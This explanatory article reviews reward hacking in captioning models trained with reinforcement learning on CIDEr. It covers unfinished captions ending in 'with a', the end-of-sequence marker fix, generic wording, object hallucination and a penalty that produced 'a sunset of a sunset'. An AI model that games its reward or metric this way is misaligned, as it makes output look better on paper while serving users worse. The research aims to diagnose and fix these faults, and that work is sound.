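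How much the captions improved is less certain. The DCASE results also include Sentence-BERT similarity, which uses a neural network to compare a caption's meaning with that of the references. Two of the Hanyang entries have the same size and design, but only one was trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised CIDEr from 0.486 to 0.520, but Sentence-BERT similarity fell from 0.527 to 0.522. Broken endings may have lowered the similarity score a little, but it shows no sign of the improvement seen in CIDEr. In 2024 DCASE switched its ranking to FENSE, which combines Sentence-BERT similarity with a fluency penalty, and kept SPIDEr only for comparison.

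## Why did so many captions end in fragments such as "with a"?

The Hanyang team lost first place in the 2023 audio challenge because of broken endings that image captioning models had also produced years earlier. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) includes several examples from a model trained with SCST. "A tall building with a clock tower with a" scored 160.1 on CIDEr and "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a" scored 146.5, while the model's average was about 102.

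Guo and colleagues found bad endings in none of the captions the model wrote after supervised training, but in almost half of those it wrote after reinforcement learning with SCST. People don't end captions this way, so the model must have learned these endings from the reward, not from the training captions.

### What the fragment earns

A small example shows where the points come from. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a couch, and three people have described it:

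- a dog on a couch with a blanket
- a brown dog is asleep on a couch
- a small dog is lying on a couch

The model's caption, "a dog on a couch", is true and grammatical but three words shorter than each reference. How would adding "with a" change its CIDEr-D score?

To simplify the arithmetic, the example uses plain counts instead of shares of the sentence, and only three rarity weights. The word "a" occurs in the references of almost every picture, so its weight is 0. Other n-grams made only of common words, such as "with", "on a" and "with a", have a weight of 1, and all the rest have a weight of 5.

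Take the pairs of words first, and only the first reference. The caption contains "a dog", "dog on", "on a" and "a couch", with weights 5, 5, 1 and 5, whose squares add up to 76. The reference contains the same four pairs plus "couch with", "with a" and "a blanket", which brings its total to 127. Every pair in the caption also occurs in the reference, so the similarity is

$$\frac{76}{\sqrt{76}\,\sqrt{127}}=0.77.$$

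Adding "with a" gives the caption two more matching pairs, "couch with" and "with a". Its total rises to 102 and the similarity to 0.90.

To get the full score, CIDEr-D repeats this for runs of one, three and four words and for the other two references, averages the results, and applies the length penalty. The table shows the scores of four captions on a scale of 0 to 10. The last column counts the end-of-sequence marker as a word.

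| Caption | Score without the marker | Score with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| a dog on a couch | 3.90 | 4.32 |
| a dog on a couch with a | 4.69 | 4.20 |
| a dog on a couch with a pillow (wrong) | 4.14 | 3.74 |
| a dog on a couch with a blanket (right) | 4.88 | 4.80 |

Without the marker, adding the meaningless "with a" raises the score by 20%. A little over half of the gain comes from length, because the caption is now one word short instead of three, which lifts the length factor from 0.88 to 0.99. The rest comes from matching n-grams. Similarity to the first reference rises from 0.73 to 0.88, while similarity to the other two, which don't contain "with a", falls only from 0.30 to 0.27. *Meta Learning for Image Captioning* (Li, Chen and Liu, 2019) describes the pattern as reward hacking and attributes it to the same two features of CIDEr: its penalty for short captions and the low weight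 it puts on common phrases.

The scores also suggest why the model stops at "a" instead of adding a noun. Nouns are rare, so a wrong one lowers the score a lot. In the example, the right noun adds 0.19 to the fragment's score, and a wrong one subtracts 0.55. On average, then, the model scores higher by stopping at "with a" unless its noun has more than about a three-quarters chance of being right.

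Counting the end-of-sequence marker as a word reverses this. The marker by itself adds nothing to the score, because it occurs in the references of every picture and so has a rarity weight of zero. It also doesn't change the differences in length, because every sentence gains one word.

The change comes from longer n-grams that contain the marker. The second and third references both end in "on a couch", so the complete caption now gets credit for "couch", "a couch" and "on a couch", each followed by the marker. The fragment doesn't get that credit, and its own n-grams with the marker, such as "a" followed by the marker, match nothing and lower its similarity to the references. For pairs of words, similarity to the second reference rises from 0.24 to 0.38 for the complete caption and falls from 0.21 to 0.17 for the fragment.

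The complete caption now scores higher overall, 4.32 to 4.20, so a model that is unsure about the blanket does best to stop after "couch". The margin is narrow because the example gives every rarer n-gram the same weight. People rarely end a caption with "a", so CIDEr-D's real rarity weights would penalize that ending more heavily.

Hu and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, that the marker has more weight than function words such as "a" and "with". That can't be true of the marker alone, because its weight is zero, but it is true of most of the longer n-grams that contain it.

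*Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows the same gain on real data from audio captioning. Its example compares the reference "Paper crackling with female speaking lightly in the background" with the candidate "Wind blowing lightly followed by a female speaking", which is already half wrong. Adding "and in the" to the end of the candidate raises CIDEr from 0.41 to 0.64 and ROUGE-L from 0.23 to 0.40. SPICE stays at 0.44 because the three words add no new fact.

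### A fix in an appendix

Rennie and colleagues had run into this problem while developing SCST. An appendix to their paper describes the fragments and the fix, which is to count the marker as a word when computing the reward. They noted that CIDEr-D's safeguards had not prevented the fragments.

Those safeguards allow such fragments. Clipping only catches repetition, and one extra "with a" is often within its limit. The length penalty discourages padding in long captions but encourages it in captions that are too short.

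The fix also worked in *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (December 2017), which reports captions such as "a woman is talking to a" from models trained on CIDEr. Adding the marker to the reference captions, as Rennie and colleagues had suggested, prevented most of the incomplete sentences. An easy and effective remedy was in print within about a year of SCST. But as Hu and colleagues point out, Rennie and colleagues had given only a few examples and no figures, so readers couldn't tell how common the fault was or how much it affected scores.

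### How much of the gain was fragments?

Those figures come from Guo and colleagues, who trained two captioning models, one with attention (the ability to focus on parts of the picture) and one without. They then deleted the bad endings and scored the captions again.

| Model | Training | CIDEr | CIDEr with bad endings deleted | Captions with bad endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | Cross-entropy | 89.8 | – | 0% |
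| Without attention | SCST | 101.8 | 96.1 | 46.4% |
| Without attention | SCST with n-gram constraint | 96.7 | – | 0% |
| With attention | Cross-entropy | 95.1 | – | 0% |
| With attention | SCST | 105.7 | 100.8 | 43.7% |
| With attention | SCST with n-gram constraint | 102.0 | – | 0% |

SCST raised CIDEr by 12.0 points for the simpler model and 10.6 for the model with attention. Deleting the fragments reduced those gains by 5.7 and 4.9 points, so nearly half of the apparent improvement came from words that made the captions worse. Some of the improvement in BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L remained, but both models' METEOR scores fell slightly below those of their supervised starting points (23.9 against 24.2, and 24.1 against 24.8).

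*Improving Audio Caption Fluency with Automatic Error Correction* (2023) found a similar pattern in audio captions. When a program repaired faulty sentences from models trained by reinforcement learning, CIDEr fell slightly and a neural measure of meaning barely changed.

Guo and colleagues addressed the problem by restricting which words the model could choose, rather than by using the marker. From the COCO training captions they collected every run of four words (or three, in another version) and discarded those that occurred fewer than five times. During reinforcement learning, the model could pick a word only if that word and the ones just before it formed one of the remaining runs. This cut the number of choices at each step from more than 9,000 to 56 on average.

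The constraint removed all the bad endings, probably because the end-of-sequence marker is one of the choices and people don't end captions with "couch with a". Training also took about half as long, partly because of a second change, which was to sample ten captions for each picture and learn from the best one.

The four-word version scored about a point higher than the SCST captions did after their fragments were deleted, and the three-word version scored slightly lower. A later variant did better. It replaced the list of runs with a small language model, trained on COCO captions, that ruled out improbable next words. With attention, this variant scored 105.9 with no bad endings, about the same as the 105.7 that plain SCST scored with its fragments included. High scores therefore didn't require fragments, at least on these images.

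On the official COCO server, plain SCST still scored higher on CIDEr (109.3) than the four-word constraint (104.7) or the language-model variant (104.3), even though 72.7% of its captions there had bad endings. Guo and colleagues don't explain why that share was so much higher than in their own tests.

Ten volunteers also compared captions for 200 test images, with at least five volunteers judging each image. For each image, they saw one caption from the SCST model with attention and one from the same model with the four-word constraint, in random order. They preferred the constrained model's caption 400 times and the other caption 251 times, and judged the two about equal 349 times. The constrained model was therefore preferred in 61% of the comparisons that had a winner, although it scored 4.6 points lower on the server.

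The preference is clear but milder than the ugliness of the fragments might suggest. More than half of the SCST captions in Guo and colleagues' tests had normal endings, which limits how often the constraint could help. The 251 losses show that volunteers often preferred the SCST caption for other reasons. The study didn't include a comparison with SCST captions whose fragments had been deleted, which would have shown how much of the preference was about endings.

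### Leaving out the marker

Five years later, Hu and colleagues measured the marker's effect. They trained a transformer captioning model on COCO, first with cross-entropy and then for 20 epochs with SCST. They repeated this from four random starting points, each time running SCST twice from the same supervised model, once counting the marker and once leaving it out.

The marker can be included or left out at two steps of the calculation, which gives four combinations. One step counts how many pictures each n-gram occurs for, which sets the rarity weights. The other compares a sampled caption with the references.

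| | Rarity weights include the marker | Rarity weights leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison includes the marker** | Baseline score, no bad endings | Lower score, bad endings |
| **Comparison leaves it out** | Lower score, bad endings | Higher score, bad endings |

Including the marker in only one of the two places produces both bad endings and a lower score. Most public implementations included it in both places or neither, so Hu and colleagues compared those two options. The scores below are CIDEr-D averages over the four runs.

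| Training | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Marker counted | 126.9 | 128.9 |
| Marker left out | 129.8 | 130.9 |
| Marker left out, bad endings deleted | 126.0 | 127.3 |

Leaving out the marker raised the score in every run, by up to 4.3 points on the validation images and 2.8 on the test images. About half of the captions had bad endings, and 89.8% of those ended in "a".

Deleting the bad endings more than erased the gain in seven of eight comparisons, leaving the captions with lower scores than those of the model trained with the marker. The damage therefore went beyond a few surplus words that could be cut afterwards. One plausible reason is that a model that can earn points with "with a" is less likely to use its last few words to describe the picture than a model that has to finish its sentence properly.

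The share of captions with bad endings rose during training and levelled off near 50%. Hu and colleagues could not find a rule that predicts which captions end in a fragment. The dog on the couch example suggests that fragments appear where people often continue with "with a" but the model gives no following word a high probability, though they did not test this.

### Why the exploit survived

The fix lowers a model's leaderboard score. Leaderboards score captions as plain text, with no marker at the end, so a team that counts the marker in its reward is not training on exactly the score that decides its rank. The new reward no longer favored fragments, but researchers still ranked higher if their models wrote them.

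Two or three points mattered because yearly gains were about that small. Hu and colleagues give the best scores of 2019 and 2020 as 129.6 and 131.4. When they retrained AoANet, the leading system of 2019, without the marker, its score on the test images rose from 127.6 to 131.0. This was close to the 131.8 they measured for X-Transformer, the leading system of 2020, so omitting one token improved the score about as much as a year of work on better models.

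Hu and colleagues read the code of published systems to see how many teams had done this. Sample captions in a paper would not have reliably shown it, since about half of the captions from an affected model look normal. Of 25 systems from 2018 to 2022, 12 counted the marker, eight left it out, and five had no code available. The 17 systems from 2020 to 2022 include all eight that left it out, along with eight that counted it and one that had no code available.

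Competition explains part of this. Hu and colleagues describe researchers who know about the problem and have to choose between a lower score and bad captions, and newcomers who don't know about it and adopt whichever public code scores highest. But the survey doesn't show that any team left out the marker on purpose. Teams may have overlooked such a small detail or reused code that already omitted it. Two of the eight systems share a single code repository, and two more come from repositories of the same research group. The highest score in the survey, 154.9, belongs to OFA, which counted the marker, so the exploit wasn't necessary to win.

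In either case, systems that produced broken captions had a small advantage on the leaderboard, and the scores didn't show where it came from.

Hu and colleagues released SacreEOS, a program that produces a signature, a short line of text for researchers to print beside their results. The signature records whether the reward counted the end marker, whether the rarity weights did, which metric and settings the researchers used, and how they computed the baseline. They modeled it on SacreBLEU, which addresses a similar ambiguity in machine translation, where different ways of splitting text into words change the BLEU score. Researchers with existing systems can get a signature by answering a few questions. New projects can use the program's own implementation of SCST, which generates the signature automatically.

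The *SacreEOS* project page describes a demonstration that trains a small model on a sample of COCO, with and without the end-of-sequence marker. The expected result is no bad endings with the marker and 531 without it.

The signature was meant to make scores comparable and to warn readers that a model's captions may be broken, but it leaves the incentive in place. The program offers both ways of training and recommends neither, because Hu and colleagues thought both were too widely used in established systems to declare either one correct. The program also can't detect false answers when researchers fill in the details by hand.

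### Did practice change?

Training on CIDEr is still common. *Dual-Stream Collaborative Transformer for Image Captioning* (2026) pre-trains with cross-entropy, fine-tunes on CIDEr-D, and lists its scores beside those of other published systems. *HIMEC* (2026), which describes changes between satellite or aerial images of the same place, uses SCST for its second training stage.

It is often hard to tell from the papers whether such systems count the marker. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (Liang, 2025) compared SCST with GRPO on COCO, using CIDEr as the reward for both. GRPO reached 100.0 and SCST 97.6. The paper gives the CIDEr formula, the learning rates and the number of sampled captions, but not whether the reward included the marker, and it has no signature. The comparison between the two methods is still fair if both used the same reward. But the 2.4-point difference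 is about the size of the effect Hu and colleagues measured, so comparing these scores with other papers' would mean little without knowing whether the marker was included. A survey of code published since 2022 would be much better evidence of what the field does than this one paper.

The clearest change came in audio captioning, where DCASE switched its metric first to SPIDEr-FL and then to FENSE. Zhou and colleagues, who devised FENSE, built its fluency detector by training a neural network to recognise errors they had added to good captions, such as an "and a" at the end. In a test on 723 machine-written captions, the detector caught 76% of the faulty ones, and 97% of the captions it flagged were faulty.

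The fluency penalty also brought scores closer to human judgment. Zhou and colleagues had people choose the better of two captions for the same recording. On one of their two datasets, BLEU-1 gave the higher score to the caption people chose in 62.4% of cases without the penalty and 75.3% with it. *AVI-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process sound and video together, also uses FENSE to grade captions. On a leaderboard that uses FENSE, a fragment lowers a team's rank, so teams have a reason to prevent fragments whether or not anyone reads the code.

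Image captioning has partly moved on to longer descriptions, where CIDEr is of little use. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) tested captioning models against detailed human descriptions averaging 136 words, and all the models scored at or near zero on CIDEr. They attribute this to the growing number of unmatched n-grams. If they used the CIDEr-D formula, the length penalty alone would have produced such scores, because it multiplies the score of a caption that is 100 words too short by a number indistinguishable from zero.

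Models trained on COCO have learned to stop after about ten words, so Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva trained them to make the end-of-sequence marker less probable, with no other reward. On one set of images, captions from a model called PaliGemma grew from 10 words to 21, while their coherence, as rated by GPT-4, fell from 3.59 to 3.25 out of 5. Forbidding the marker during generation, without this training, produced captions of 33 words with a coherence of 1.89. The trained models' longer captions contained more correct detail, but they also mentioned more things that were not in the picture.

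## Why did captions become generic and name objects that were not there?

Two faults of captioning models trained by reinforcement learning are harder to notice than an unfinished caption like "a dog on a couch with a", because the sentences are complete and fluent. Some captions are so general that they would fit hundreds of pictures, which becomes obvious only when someone reads many of them side by side. Others mention an object that is not in the picture, which a reader can't tell from the caption alone.

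### One caption for many pictures

*Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) includes two photographs, one of a jetliner taking off from a runway and one of a jet above the clouds. A model trained with SCST on CIDEr wrote "a large airplane is flying in the sky" for both. The model wrote only 2,640 different captions for 5,000 validation images.

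Supervised models already tended to write generic captions. *Speaking the Same Language* (2017) shows one, trained only with cross-entropy, that gave four pictures the same caption. SCST narrowed the wording further. In *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto counted the distinct words in three models' captions for the 5,000 Karpathy test images. Each model had a vocabulary of about 9,500 words.

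| Model | Training | Distinct words | Distinct captions | CIDEr | Right picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in | Cross-entropy | 689 | 2,845 | 110.7 | 19.0% |
| Att2in | SCST | 445 | 2,524 | 117.4 | 16.3% |
| UpDown | Cross-entropy | 878 | 3,126 | 109.2 | 21.8% |
| UpDown | SCST | 577 | 3,103 | 122.7 | 21.1% |
| Transformer | Cross-entropy | 935 | 3,599 | 112.2 | 26.5% |
| Transformer | SCST | 753 | 3,433 | 127.7 | 26.6% |

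The last column gives the results of an image retrieval test. A separate neural network ranks all 5,000 pictures by how well they fit each caption, and the score is the share of captions for which the right picture ranks first.

SCST cut the vocabulary by about a third in the two older models and by a fifth in the Transformer. Even the Transformer gave four different pictures the same caption. It never wrote words such as "tied" and "docked", which were needed to tell the pictures apart. CIDEr rose by 7 to 16 points, but the captions became no better at identifying their pictures, and Att2in's became worse.

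Captions lost some detail about colour and size when Luo and colleagues trained their model with SCST on CIDEr. On SPICE, which can score each kind of fact separately, the model's score for objects rose from 36.4 to 38.4, but its score for colours fell from 11.8 to 7.2 and its score for sizes fell from 3.7 to 2.4.

### How sampling works against rare words

Honda and colleagues attribute the loss of rare words to the way SCST gathers its examples. After supervised training, a captioning model already gives common words too much probability. SCST then learns only from captions that the model samples, which contain mostly common words. Because SCST can reward only the words in those samples, it shifts probability from rare words to common ones.

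Suppose "moored" is the best word for a boat, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001 and gives "sitting" 0.60. If training samples one caption for this picture in each of 20 epochs, "moored" has only about a 2% chance of ever being sampled. Whenever a caption with "sitting" scores higher than the greedy caption, the update makes "sitting" more likely and every other word less likely. When such a caption scores lower, "sitting" becomes less likely, but most of the freed probability goes to other words that were already likely.

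Honda and colleagues sampled five captions for every training picture and sorted the words by how often people use them. The SCST model's samples relied more on the most common words than the cross-entropy model's samples or the human captions did. In each prediction, the SCST models typically assigned 99% of the probability to the five most probable words.

### The dispute over peaky distributions

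The idea that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few words came from research on translation. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) called this the peakiness effect and argued that it can occur even when the reward carries no information.

Suppose every output earns a reward of 1, with no baseline, and the model gives one word a probability of 0.90. Nine times out of ten, training samples that word and raises its logit by 0.10 (before multiplying by the learning rate). The rest of the time, it samples another word, and the logit falls by 0.90. Over many samples, the changes cancel. But the same context rarely comes up more than a few times when training a translation model, so in most contexts only the increases happen.

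Choshen and colleagues then trained a German-to-English translation model with REINFORCE. A reward based on BLEU raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, and a constant reward of 1 raised it to 30.72. They concluded that the gain might come from the sharper distribution rather than the reward. Their suspicion grew when they subtracted a baseline to bring the average reward to zero and the model didn't learn at all.

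They also simulated how hard it is to make a better word the most probable one. The best word received a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable words received 1, and all others received 0. After 100,000 updates, the best word had become the most probable only when it had started as the second most probable.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed part of this. When they continued training a model on the kind of text it had already been trained on, no method gained much more than half a BLEU point, so an informative reward could add little. They then adapted a model to an unfamiliar kind of text. A policy gradient with an average-reward baseline raised BLEU from 20.35 to 24.53, and a related method that compares five samples raised it to 27.08. A constant reward left BLEU at 20.35, although it sharpened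 the model's output distribution more than any other method they tried. They also found that sampling unlikely words more often moved more of the correct words out of the model's lowest ranks.

Both studies found that policy gradients usually sharpen the distribution, and Honda and colleagues' explanation requires only that finding. The reward does matter in captioning, contrary to the stronger suspicion that it hardly does. Under SCST, a constant reward would leave the model unchanged, because the sampled and greedy captions would get the same reward and the advantage would always be zero. Models trained on METEOR and on CIDEr also ended up with very different scores, though they started from the same supervised model.

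SCST favours a sharper distribution over captions, whatever the reward. It maximises the average score, which can't exceed the score of the best caption, so the optimum is to put all the probability on that caption. The SCST objective has no term to counteract this, and the jump in word probabilities in Rennie and colleagues' examples is consistent with it.

Sampling several captions for one picture should therefore produce less variety after SCST. Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, measured this by drawing ten captions per picture and computing the CIDEr similarity between every pair. With $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ as the eigenvalues of the resulting table of similarities, and $m$ as the number of captions, their score is

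$$\text{diversity}=-\log_m\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

Ten identical captions have only one eigenvalue above zero and score 0, while ten captions with no n-grams in common have equal eigenvalues and score 1. On 100 pictures, the scores correlated at 0.62 with people's ratings of variety.

Captions sampled from a CIDEr-trained model were almost always the same. Those from the cross-entropy version nearly always differed, but many were inaccurate. Human captions were far more varied than the CIDEr-trained model's and more accurate than the cross-entropy model's. Wang and Chan got closer to the human balance of variety and accuracy by combining the cross-entropy loss with the CIDEr reward during reinforcement learning.

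But a model that always writes the same caption for one picture can still write a different, specific caption for the next. Explaining why the favoured captions were generic also requires looking at the reward.

### Why CIDEr favours common wording

CIDEr can discourage specific captions, even though Vedantam and colleagues gave rare n-grams more weight so that stock phrases would earn little. The weight helps only if one of the roughly five people who wrote the reference captions used the same rare word. If none of them did, the word's large weight lowers the caption's similarity to every reference. CIDEr doesn't use the picture, so it can't distinguish a correct word that nobody chose from a mistake.

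One of Honda and colleagues' SCST models captioned a photograph "a dog laying on top of a couch", which scored 133.3. A version they had adjusted to use rarer words wrote "a dog curled up asleep on a cushion", which scored 38.7. They considered both captions correct, but none of the human captions contained the second one's rarer words. In another example, "a person flying a kite in the ocean" scored 60.2, while "a man kiteboarding on top of a body of water" scored 3.5.

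A model that maximises its average CIDEr score should therefore use a specific word only when people are likely to choose it too. People don't write this way. When Honda and colleagues scored one human caption per picture against the others, the human captions averaged 88.4, below every model in the table above.

### Bringing the rare words back

Honda and colleagues made a small adjustment to a finished SCST model. They froze everything except the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a logit for each word, and trained that layer on human captions with cross-entropy for one epoch. This took about ten minutes on a single GPU.

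A second version gives more weight to words that SCST had made improbable. It multiplies the probabilities from the model being trained by those from a frozen copy of the SCST model, rescales the products to add up to one, and computes the loss from the result. Suppose both models give "sitting" 0.90 and "moored" 0.10. If the human caption has "sitting", the ordinary loss of 0.105 shrinks to 0.012, so training hardly changes the model. If it has "moored", the loss grows from 2.30 to 4.41. The model can write its captions with its own probabilities or with the combined ones.

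| Transformer | Distinct words | Distinct captions | CIDEr | Right picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCST | 753 | 3,433 | 127.7 | 26.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1,458 | 3,959 | 118.7 | 30.6% |
| Weighted fine-tuning, own probabilities | 1,776 | 4,274 | 103.1 | 32.5% |
| Weighted fine-tuning, combined probabilities | 1,964 | 4,373 | 107.3 | 33.5% |

The last version used more than twice as many words as the SCST model and identified its pictures more often, but it scored 20.4 points lower on CIDEr, a larger drop than the 15.5 points SCST had gained over cross-entropy training. All the fine-tuned versions also beat the cross-entropy model's 26.5% on retrieval. Since retraining one layer was enough to recover the visual details, the SCST model seems to have kept them internally and mainly stopped including them in its captions.

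This large drop in CIDEr did not come with lower human ratings. Honda and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate captions of 50 pictures, using the 1,776-word version, which had lost 24.6 points. On scales from 1 to 5, its captions averaged 4.45 for correctness and 4.84 for fluency, compared with 4.42 and 4.83 for the SCST model. Workers also found that its captions described more of what was characteristic of each picture. At this level, much of the CIDEr score seems to measure agreement with the most common wording. However, the sample was small, and ratings so close to the maximum leave little room to detect a difference.

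Rare words are also not always informative. The fine-tuned model replaced "a sheep laying on the grass in a field" with "an animal that is laying down on some grass", because people write "animal" less often than "sheep".

### Rewarding captions that identify their picture

Luo and colleagues had tried to fix the reward itself. They used a network that gives a picture $I$ and a caption $c$ a similarity $s(I,c)$, and subtracted a penalty from CIDEr when the caption fitted other pictures too well. For each caption, the penalty is

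$$L(c,I)=\max_{c'}\big[0.2+s(I,c')-s(I,c)\big]_+ +\max_{I'}\big[0.2+s(I',c)-s(I,c)\big]_+,$$

where $c'$ and $I'$ are the other captions and pictures in a batch of 128, and $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The penalty disappears only when the caption fits its own picture better than any other picture by a margin of 0.2, and the picture fits its own caption better than any other caption by the same margin. The full reward is CIDEr minus $\lambda$ times the penalty.

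They tested captions on 1,000 pairs of similar pictures. Five Mechanical Turk workers read a caption and picked the picture they thought it described.

| Captions | CIDEr | Network picks the right picture | At least four of five people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 122.0 | 68.6% | 59.1% |
| SCST on CIDEr | 126.0 | 68.2% | 56.0% |
| SCST with penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 127.7 | 72.6% | 61.7% |
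| SCST with penalty, $\lambda=10$ | 114.3 | 79.8% | 64.6% |
| Human | – | 74.3% | 82.4% |

Even CIDEr improved slightly with the light penalty. The heavy penalty raised the number of distinct captions for the validation images from 2,640 to 4,471, and people could identify more of the pictures. So the same training method produced much less generic captions once the reward favoured them.

The heavy penalty also led to a new kind of reward hacking. For a picture of a plane at sunset, the model wrote a caption that began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset". The table shows that the network identified more pictures from the model's captions than from human ones, but people did far better with the human captions. A second network of the same design, not used in the training, also did better with the model's captions (79.1% against 74.1%), so checking with it would not have revealed the problem.

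Changing the reward doesn't fully remove the pressure on rare words. Honda and colleagues also examined another group's models, including one trained on a reward that combined CLIPScore with a grammar score. That model used 952 distinct words, compared with 691 for a similar model trained on CIDEr and 1,174 for a cross-entropy model. Yet it wrote 4,847 distinct captions for the 5,000 pictures, while the other two each wrote about 3,650. This suggests that SCST tends to shrink the vocabulary under either reward, while the choice of reward largely determines whether different pictures get different captions.

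### Counting objects that are not in the picture

The other fault that reads as good English is naming something that isn't there, which researchers call object hallucination. It matters most to blind and partially sighted users, many of whom would rather have a correct caption than a detailed one. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised a measure of it called CHAIR, with two versions:

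$$\text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions that mention an absent object}}{\text{all captions}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all mentions of objects}}.$$

CHAIR covers the 80 kinds of object that COCO's annotators outlined. A program searches the caption for the objects' names and synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if the annotators outlined it or if any of the human captions mentions it. Both sources are necessary because people leave objects out of their captions, and the annotators labelled dining tables but not coffee tables. CHAIR does not detect wrong colours, wrong actions or any object outside the 80 kinds.

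Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models before and after SCST on CIDEr. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas later trained four more models in *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021). Two of these also received a list of the objects that a detector had found in the picture. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an absent object, which is the first version of CHAIR.

| Model | CIDEr before SCST | CIDEr after | Hallucination before | Hallucination after |
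|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rohrbach and colleagues** | | | | |
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown with detected regions | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| **Biten and colleagues** | | | | |
| UpDown | 108.4 | 121.5 | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| AoA | 111.0 | 127.2 | 9.1% | 9.6% |
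| UpDown with object list | 112.7 | 124.7 | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| AoA with object list | 110.0 | 119.6 | 7.1% | 7.8% |

CIDEr rose in all nine cases, and hallucination rose in six. The largest increase was in TopDown, where about 260 more captions in 5,000 named an absent object. Biten and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that SCST makes models hallucinate more, because the increase for AoA is about 25 captions, which could be chance, and the UpDown model with an object list hallucinated less. In Rohrbach and colleagues' results, hallucination rose in the three models with attention and stayed the same or fell slightly in the two without it, which had the highest rates to begin with.

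### Why a wrong object costs so little

Rohrbach and colleagues suspected that CIDEr doesn't penalise hallucination enough, and the example of the dog on the couch shows how this can happen. With the end-of-sequence marker counted, adding the imaginary pillow lowered the plain caption's score by 0.58 points, while adding the real blanket raised it by 0.48. At those values, a model can raise its average score by naming an object it is unsure of, as long as such guesses are wrong less than about 45% of the time. With the marker left out, even the caption with the pillow scored higher than the plain true one.

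A wrong noun lowers the score only slightly because it affects only the few n-grams that contain it. The words leading up to the noun can also raise the score. In Rohrbach and colleagues' main example, the image shows a woman talking on a phone, with no bench. "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scored 87 on CIDEr, compared with 54 for "a woman is talking on a cell phone".

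They also prevented the supervised TopDown model from naming any absent object. For one picture with no cat in it, the model's original caption, "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", scored 69.7 on CIDEr, while the replacement, "a bed with a blanket and a pillow on it", scored 52.5. Across the test captions of three models, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of hallucination was only 0.19 to 0.26. For SPICE it was slightly higher, at 0.22 to 0.32.

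The guesses come largely from which words usually follow others. Invented objects tended to appear late in the caption, at about the sixth word of nine. The most common one in almost every model was a dining table, often after "sitting" or "on top of". Rohrbach and colleagues trained a language model to predict each word from the preceding words, without seeing the picture. The captioning models that hallucinated most made errors that this language model would also have predicted, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli.

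Rennie and colleagues had a more favourable impression of SCST, and thought its captions were more accurate on pictures of objects in unusual settings, such as the blue boat beside a building. Both findings could be right, because their impression was based on a small number of pictures and an ensemble of attention models, while CHAIR averages over thousands of mostly ordinary scenes. Rohrbach and colleagues tested models on object combinations missing from the training captions, and TopDown's hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. But they tested only cross-entropy models this way, so the result doesn't show whether SCST helps or hurts on unusual pictures.

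It is unclear how much of the added hallucination comes from CIDEr and how much from reinforcement learning itself. The clearest test would be to train a model with SCST on a reward that directly penalised absent objects, but neither group did this. Some indirect evidence suggests that CIDEr contributes. Replacing greedy decoding with a wide beam search reduced hallucination in the cross-entropy models, but raised it from 10.8% to 12.2% in Att2In after SCST, so the captions that training had made most probable were also less truthful. Rohrbach and colleagues also found that the adversarial training in *Speaking the Same Language*, which taught a model to make its captions hard to tell from human ones, lowered hallucination from 10.7% to 8.2% while CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3.

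Hallucination also depends on the quality of the model's visual information. Biten and colleagues tried to weaken the model's language habits by swapping objects in the training captions and object lists, which produced sentences such as "a fork is playing with a dog". This reduced UpDown's hallucination rate after cross-entropy training from 6.4% to 5.9% at best, a much smaller improvement than the object list itself had brought. They then dropped the swapped captions and replaced the detector's list with the true one at test time. The cross-entropy version of UpDown hallucinated in 4.5% of captions and the SCST version in 3.5%. With an accurate object list, the model had less to guess, and training on CIDEr no longer increased hallucination.

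## Were neural image-text scores safer rewards than word matching?

Unlike CIDEr, a score that compared the caption with the picture could in principle reward an accurate detail that no reference mentions and penalise an invented one. Such a score appeared in 2021, and researchers soon trained captioning models on it. The models' captions became more specific, but many were no longer sentences.

### A score that uses the picture

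The score is CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built on a pair of neural networks called CLIP. One network turns a picture into a list of 512 numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Training made the two lists similar for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar for a picture and someone else's caption. With $v$ as the picture's list and $c$ as the caption's, the score is

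$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max\big(\cos(c,v),\,0\big).$$

In practice the cosine runs from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches this to about 0 to 1. A typical caption from a supervised model has a cosine of 0.30 and scores about 0.76.

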